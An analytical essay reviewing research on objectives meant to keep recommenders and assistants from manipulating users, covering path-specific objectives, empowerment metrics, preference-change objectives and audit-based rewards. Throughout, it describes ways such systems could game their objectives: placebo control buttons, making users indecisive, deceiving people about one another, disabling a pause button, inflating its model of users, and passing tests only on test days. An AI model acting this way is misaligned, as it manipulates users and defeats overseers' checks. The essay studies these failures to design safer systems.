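Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing an incentive to control something by calculating the score as if no path in the causal influence diagram ran through it. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it on purpose. Political beliefs are an example. Few people would trust a company to specify what its users ought to believe, but the company could still ensure that its recommender is not rewarded for changing those beliefs.

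The designers choose a default, such as random recommendations, and estimate how the delicate part *Z* would develop under it. They then use this estimate to score each action *a*, in place of what the action really does to *Z*:

path-specific score of *a* = expected score if the system does *a* but *Z* develops as it would under the default

Suppose a feed shows a user one video a day for 30 days. She clicks on half of the cookery videos and 40 percent of the diet videos, but ten days of diet videos would raise her click rate on them to 70 percent. Showing only cookery videos gets 30 × 0.5 = 15 clicks, and showing only diet videos gets 10 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.7 = 18, so changing her tastes scores higher on an ordinary engagement objective. A path-specific objective scores the videos using the tastes she would have had under the default. If the default would have left her tastes unchanged, the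 diet videos score only 30 × 0.4 = 12, while the cookery videos still score 15.

A system trained this way can still exploit changes that it didn't aim for. In a small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent can reach an ice cream before it melts by pushing someone off a path into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him. The path-specific agent takes the long way round, because its score is calculated as if he were still on the path. But if it knocks him in by accident, it takes the short cut. Likewise, a path-specific feed would not try to give a user a taste for diet videos, but it would show her those videos if she developed one.

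Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built, using path-specific scores to choose which recommenders to copy. Users' interests drifted more slowly, and the recommenders stayed about as accurate. The drift didn't stop, because even random recommendations change users' interests somewhat there. Removing an incentive protects people only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people encounter many different influences. That seems less likely for someone who gets most of her news from one feed.

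### Cutting the wrong path

On the news site, Farquhar and colleagues marked users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. Loyalty then changed as fast as it had without the method. They intended this, but it also means the method protects only what designers mark as delicate. If a company marks users' tastes but not their sense of freedom, the feed has as much incentive as before to install a placebo button.

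Marking felt freedom as delicate has an unwelcome result in the toy model of the three feeds. The score then treats users as equally likely to stay under every policy:

| Policy | Ordinary total | Felt freedom fixed at its level under open steering | Felt freedom fixed at its level under real choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open steering | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Real choice | 10 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Apparent choice | 16 | 2.7 | 16 |

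Open steering now scores best whichever default the designers choose. Faking user control no longer raises the feed's score, but neither does giving people real control, which helped only because people who feel free stay. Users could at least see the steering and leave.

The designers could instead mark effective control as delicate, with the working button as the default. A placebo button would then score as if it worked, giving apparent choice a total of 10, the same as real choice. This removes the reward for disconnecting the button without adding one for connecting it, so a small maintenance cost could determine which option the system chooses.

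Each of these scores depends on a prediction that nobody can check directly, because once a user has watched a month of diet videos, nobody can observe the tastes she would have had without them. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify these effects, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. The prediction also must not depend on anything the system's action affects. Suppose the company updates its estimate of the user's "natural" tastes every month from her recent clicks. Once diet videos have raised her click rate to 70 percent, the estimate rises too, and diet videos score 21 against cookery's 15. An optimiser that planned past the next update would again gain by changing her tastes, because the change would feed into the company's estimate of her natural ones.

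### Counting what a person can bring about

A path-specific objective can at best make a system indifferent to people's control. *Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, gives designers something to reward. It measures how much a person's actions *A* can influence the future state *S′*, as the capacity of a communication channel from one to the other:

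empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)]

The mutual information I is the number of bits an observer learns about the person's action from the future state. The maximum is over all the ways she could divide her choices among her actions.

Imagine two buttons, one for more diet videos and one for fewer, and a feed that ends up with either many or few:

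| How often the feed does what the button says | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 50%, whichever button she presses | 0 bits |

The last row is a placebo, which we can detect by measuring empowerment, without asking users how they feel, but only if we count just the videos as the future state. If the state also includes which button lights up, her press always changes something, so the placebo scores a full bit. A feed could score even higher by replacing the diet buttons with a choice of 1,024 background colours, worth log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, even though she would lose the option she wanted.

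Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment instead of guessing her goal. A robot that doesn't know which room someone is heading for can still help by opening the doors. Empowerment takes a lot of computing power to calculate, so they used a less demanding proxy based on how widely a person's final positions vary when she moves at random. They report the first successful use of the idea with real people, although their assistant couldn't outperform one that knew the person's goal.

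In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) sought a method that works in more complicated settings. They reward the assistant for *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between future states and the actions a person actually takes, summed over time with later steps counting for less. They tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate human players. In a cramped kitchen the pair scored 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 with the earlier method of Du and colleagues. The assistant learned to follow the cook's lead without a model of what the cook was trying to make. It waited until the cook had put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full.

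Myers and colleagues also prove that, for a planner that looks far enough ahead, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on how well people do at their goals on average. The proof assumes that a person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world, which makes background colours matter as much as diet videos. The theorem therefore offers no protection against the 1,024 colours.

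Using people's actual behaviour creates a further problem. Observers learn little about an action from its outcome if they could already predict the action, so someone who nearly always makes the same choice scores close to zero. A user who asks for fewer diet videos on 99 days out of 100 can have at most 0.08 bits of effective empowerment, even if the button works perfectly. If she became so unsure that she pressed it at random, she could have a full bit. An assistant that could influence her would therefore gain by making her indecisive.

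Myers and colleagues warn that maximising empowerment can conflict with what people want. For example, a couple who have a child can take fewer kinds of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having children. The researchers didn't test their method on real people.

### Allowing for beliefs and mistakes

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from goals instead of information. For each goal *g* that a person might have, the AI estimates the probability V(g) that she would achieve it if she tried. Her power, in bits, is:

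W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham set ζ above 1, and use 2 in their experiment, so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, two goals that a person is certain to achieve if she tries give log₂ (1² + 1²) = 1 bit. Four goals, each with a 50 percent chance of success, give log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

The estimate allows for people choosing badly. The AI assumes that a person acts partly from habit and otherwise picks better options more often than worse ones, and β measures how reliably she does so. This limits how many options are worth offering. If each option on a menu achieves a different goal, the best number is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, and she finds the one she wants about 53 percent of the time, which gives her 2.4 bits. With 100 options, she finds it only 17 percent of the time and has 1.5 bits. Under plain empowerment, the longer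 menu would score 6.6 bits.

The AI predicts what a person will do from her own beliefs about how others behave, but it calculates her chances of success from its own estimate of what will happen. A feeling of power therefore adds nothing to the score unless it helps her succeed. The AI also assumes that she expects the worst from any action it hasn't publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham make this assumption because it rewards the AI for commitments, such as labelling a button and then doing what the label says, though they don't think people are really so suspicious.

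The same design can reward deception. Suppose people will clean up a park only if they expect their neighbours to come, and each wrongly expects to be alone. An AI could falsely tell everyone that the others have already agreed. More people could then get a clean park, so their measured power would rise even though the AI had manipulated them all. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might mislead people about one another when this makes them more effective, and suggest penalising the gap between what people expect of others and what others will do. They also calculate that the AI would usually leave a pause button working, but might disable it if it considered its own help valuable enough.

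So far they have tested the method in one small simulated world. In all five training runs, a robot that didn't know the human's goal fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way. The result is encouraging, but the robot had no opportunity to mislead anyone.

The AI's model of the person is probably the easiest thing to exploit. If the model's β drifts from 3 to 4 while the menu stays at 19 options, her measured power rises from 2.4 to 3.4 bits, even though nothing in her life has changed. Heitzig and Potham mention this danger and compare it to wishful thinking. An AI that helped to train its own model of people could get more reward by raising its estimate of β than by helping them.

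### Empowering one person at another's expense

These assistants mostly served one person with no one else present. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They generated 400 small grids with walls and movable boxes, and trained an assistant to help one simulated user in each, either by increasing her effective empowerment or by inferring her goal and helping her reach it. The table shows the share of grids in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

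| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant had a reason to harm the bystander, but some stood on the square he was trying to reach, and some froze him whenever he moved near the user. Yang and colleagues think that the goal-inferring assistant treated his movements as noise. The empowering assistant already expected him to move at random, so it had less to gain by stopping him.

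The comparison with a random assistant probably inflates some of these figures. In one layout the bystander starts trapped behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves him there because freeing him wouldn't help the user. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free him, so he does worse with the trained assistant than with the random one, but no worse than he would with no assistant.

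Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where the user's assistant had disempowered him. It made no significant difference in the rest, and the user reached her own goals significantly less often. A sum also lets the assistant disempower one person if another gains enough. Heitzig and Potham's objective limits this by adding up −2^(−W) over everyone, where W is a person's power in bits. Two people with one bit each total −1. If one of them loses that bit, the total falls below −1 however much power the other gains, so no gain to the other can make up for taking away a person's last choice between two things. Whether a trained assistant would respect this limit in a crowded grid is untested.

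The question of who counts becomes more serious when the goal is stability. Myers and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of their objective gives a system that minimises someone's empowerment, and that a politician could use such a system against opponents.

### Which preferences count

Empowerment objectives don't require knowing what people want. Trying to satisfy people's preferences instead requires deciding which version of those preferences to accept when the system can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) represents a person as a set of possible states of mind, each with its own scores for the AI's actions.

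In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he would score this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at +100. If each step counts at the value he gives it at the time, three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and the AI does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement come closest to this objective. They compare it with seven others:

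| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Can reward making her easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those she has at the end | Ignores objections she had before she changed |
| Initial | Those she had at the start | Can lock her into them |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
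| Constrained real-time | Current ones, as long as the AI doesn't alter how they develop | May leave the AI little to do |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged | Those the designers consider correct | Designers have to decide what is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | May permit only inaction |

ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) allows a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as having the AI do nothing. It then rules out any of these policies if another of them is better for at least one version and no worse for the others.

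For the accountant who was considering nursing, real-time scoring could reward the adviser for persuading her to stay in accounting, since she ends up content. Initial scoring could lead it to keep promoting nursing after she had visited a ward and hated it. Under ParetoUD, it could help her with her tax return but couldn't steer her towards either career, because the version of her who wants to be a nurse and the version who wants to stay an accountant would disagree.

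Carroll and colleagues class path-specific objectives as an example of natural shifts, and show that such an objective can still change people. They adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life if he had it. Without the AI, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. An AI scored by those natural preferences encourages him to write, and he becomes a poet who wishes he weren't. The change in his preferences doesn't raise the AI's score, but it is a side effect of his becoming a poet, which does.

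The structure of such an example cannot by itself determine which influence is acceptable. If the AI offered Bob Greek lessons that he disliked at first and later loved, the numbers could be the same, and many people would be glad it had persisted. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make contestable judgements about which influence is legitimate.

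None of the eight objectives rewards human control directly. In the model, a person's preferences apply to what happens in a given state of mind, not to the change from one state of mind to another, so a wish not to be steered can count only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also assume that the AI knows every version of the person, whereas a real system would have to learn them. ParetoUD requires unanimous consent from these versions, which would be easier to get if the system left out one who would have objected.

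Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose regulating how people's preferences develop instead of choosing one set of preferences to satisfy. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and lasting values, and treat alignment as controlling an AI's influence on all of these over time. In their proposal, the way preferences develop should be coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and empowering, and people should endorse it on reflection.

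This would at least mean examining the accountant's months with the adviser, and not only her contentment in spring. But an optimiser needs a score for endorsement, and Kanwal and Tran themselves review evidence that asking people what they prefer helps create the preference. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. A system that influences someone and also words the question about whether she approves can raise its score through either the influence or the wording.

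### Rewarding a measured effect

Mitelut and colleagues call for a separate agency term, which leaves open how to measure agency once a system has a reason to raise the number. A company could randomly block some button presses, as in an audit, and reward the feed for how much the number of diet videos differs between users whose presses it receives and users whose presses are blocked. The feed would then get no reward for lights, survey answers or flattering models of the user.

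A feed could still earn the reward without helping anyone. Cutting the share of diet videos from 30 to 5 percent for people who press gives a difference of 25 points. Raising it to 55 percent for everyone else, while leaving it at 30 for people who press, gives the same difference. Effective control has increased in the second case, since pressing now makes a large difference, but users must press to get the feed they used to get without pressing. The company could prevent this by fixing in advance what people who don't press should see.

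The company would also have to vary when it tests the feed and which topics it tests. If the feed were rewarded for passing a test on day 3, the button's effect could fade on day 4, so the company would need to choose the test dates at random. If the company tested only diet videos, the feed could ignore requests about betting.

Another option is to leave the measurement out of training and use it only to decide which versions to launch. Training would then not directly reward the feed for gaming the test. But if a company built hundreds of versions and kept the most engaging of those that passed, it might keep one that passed only because of a flaw in the test.
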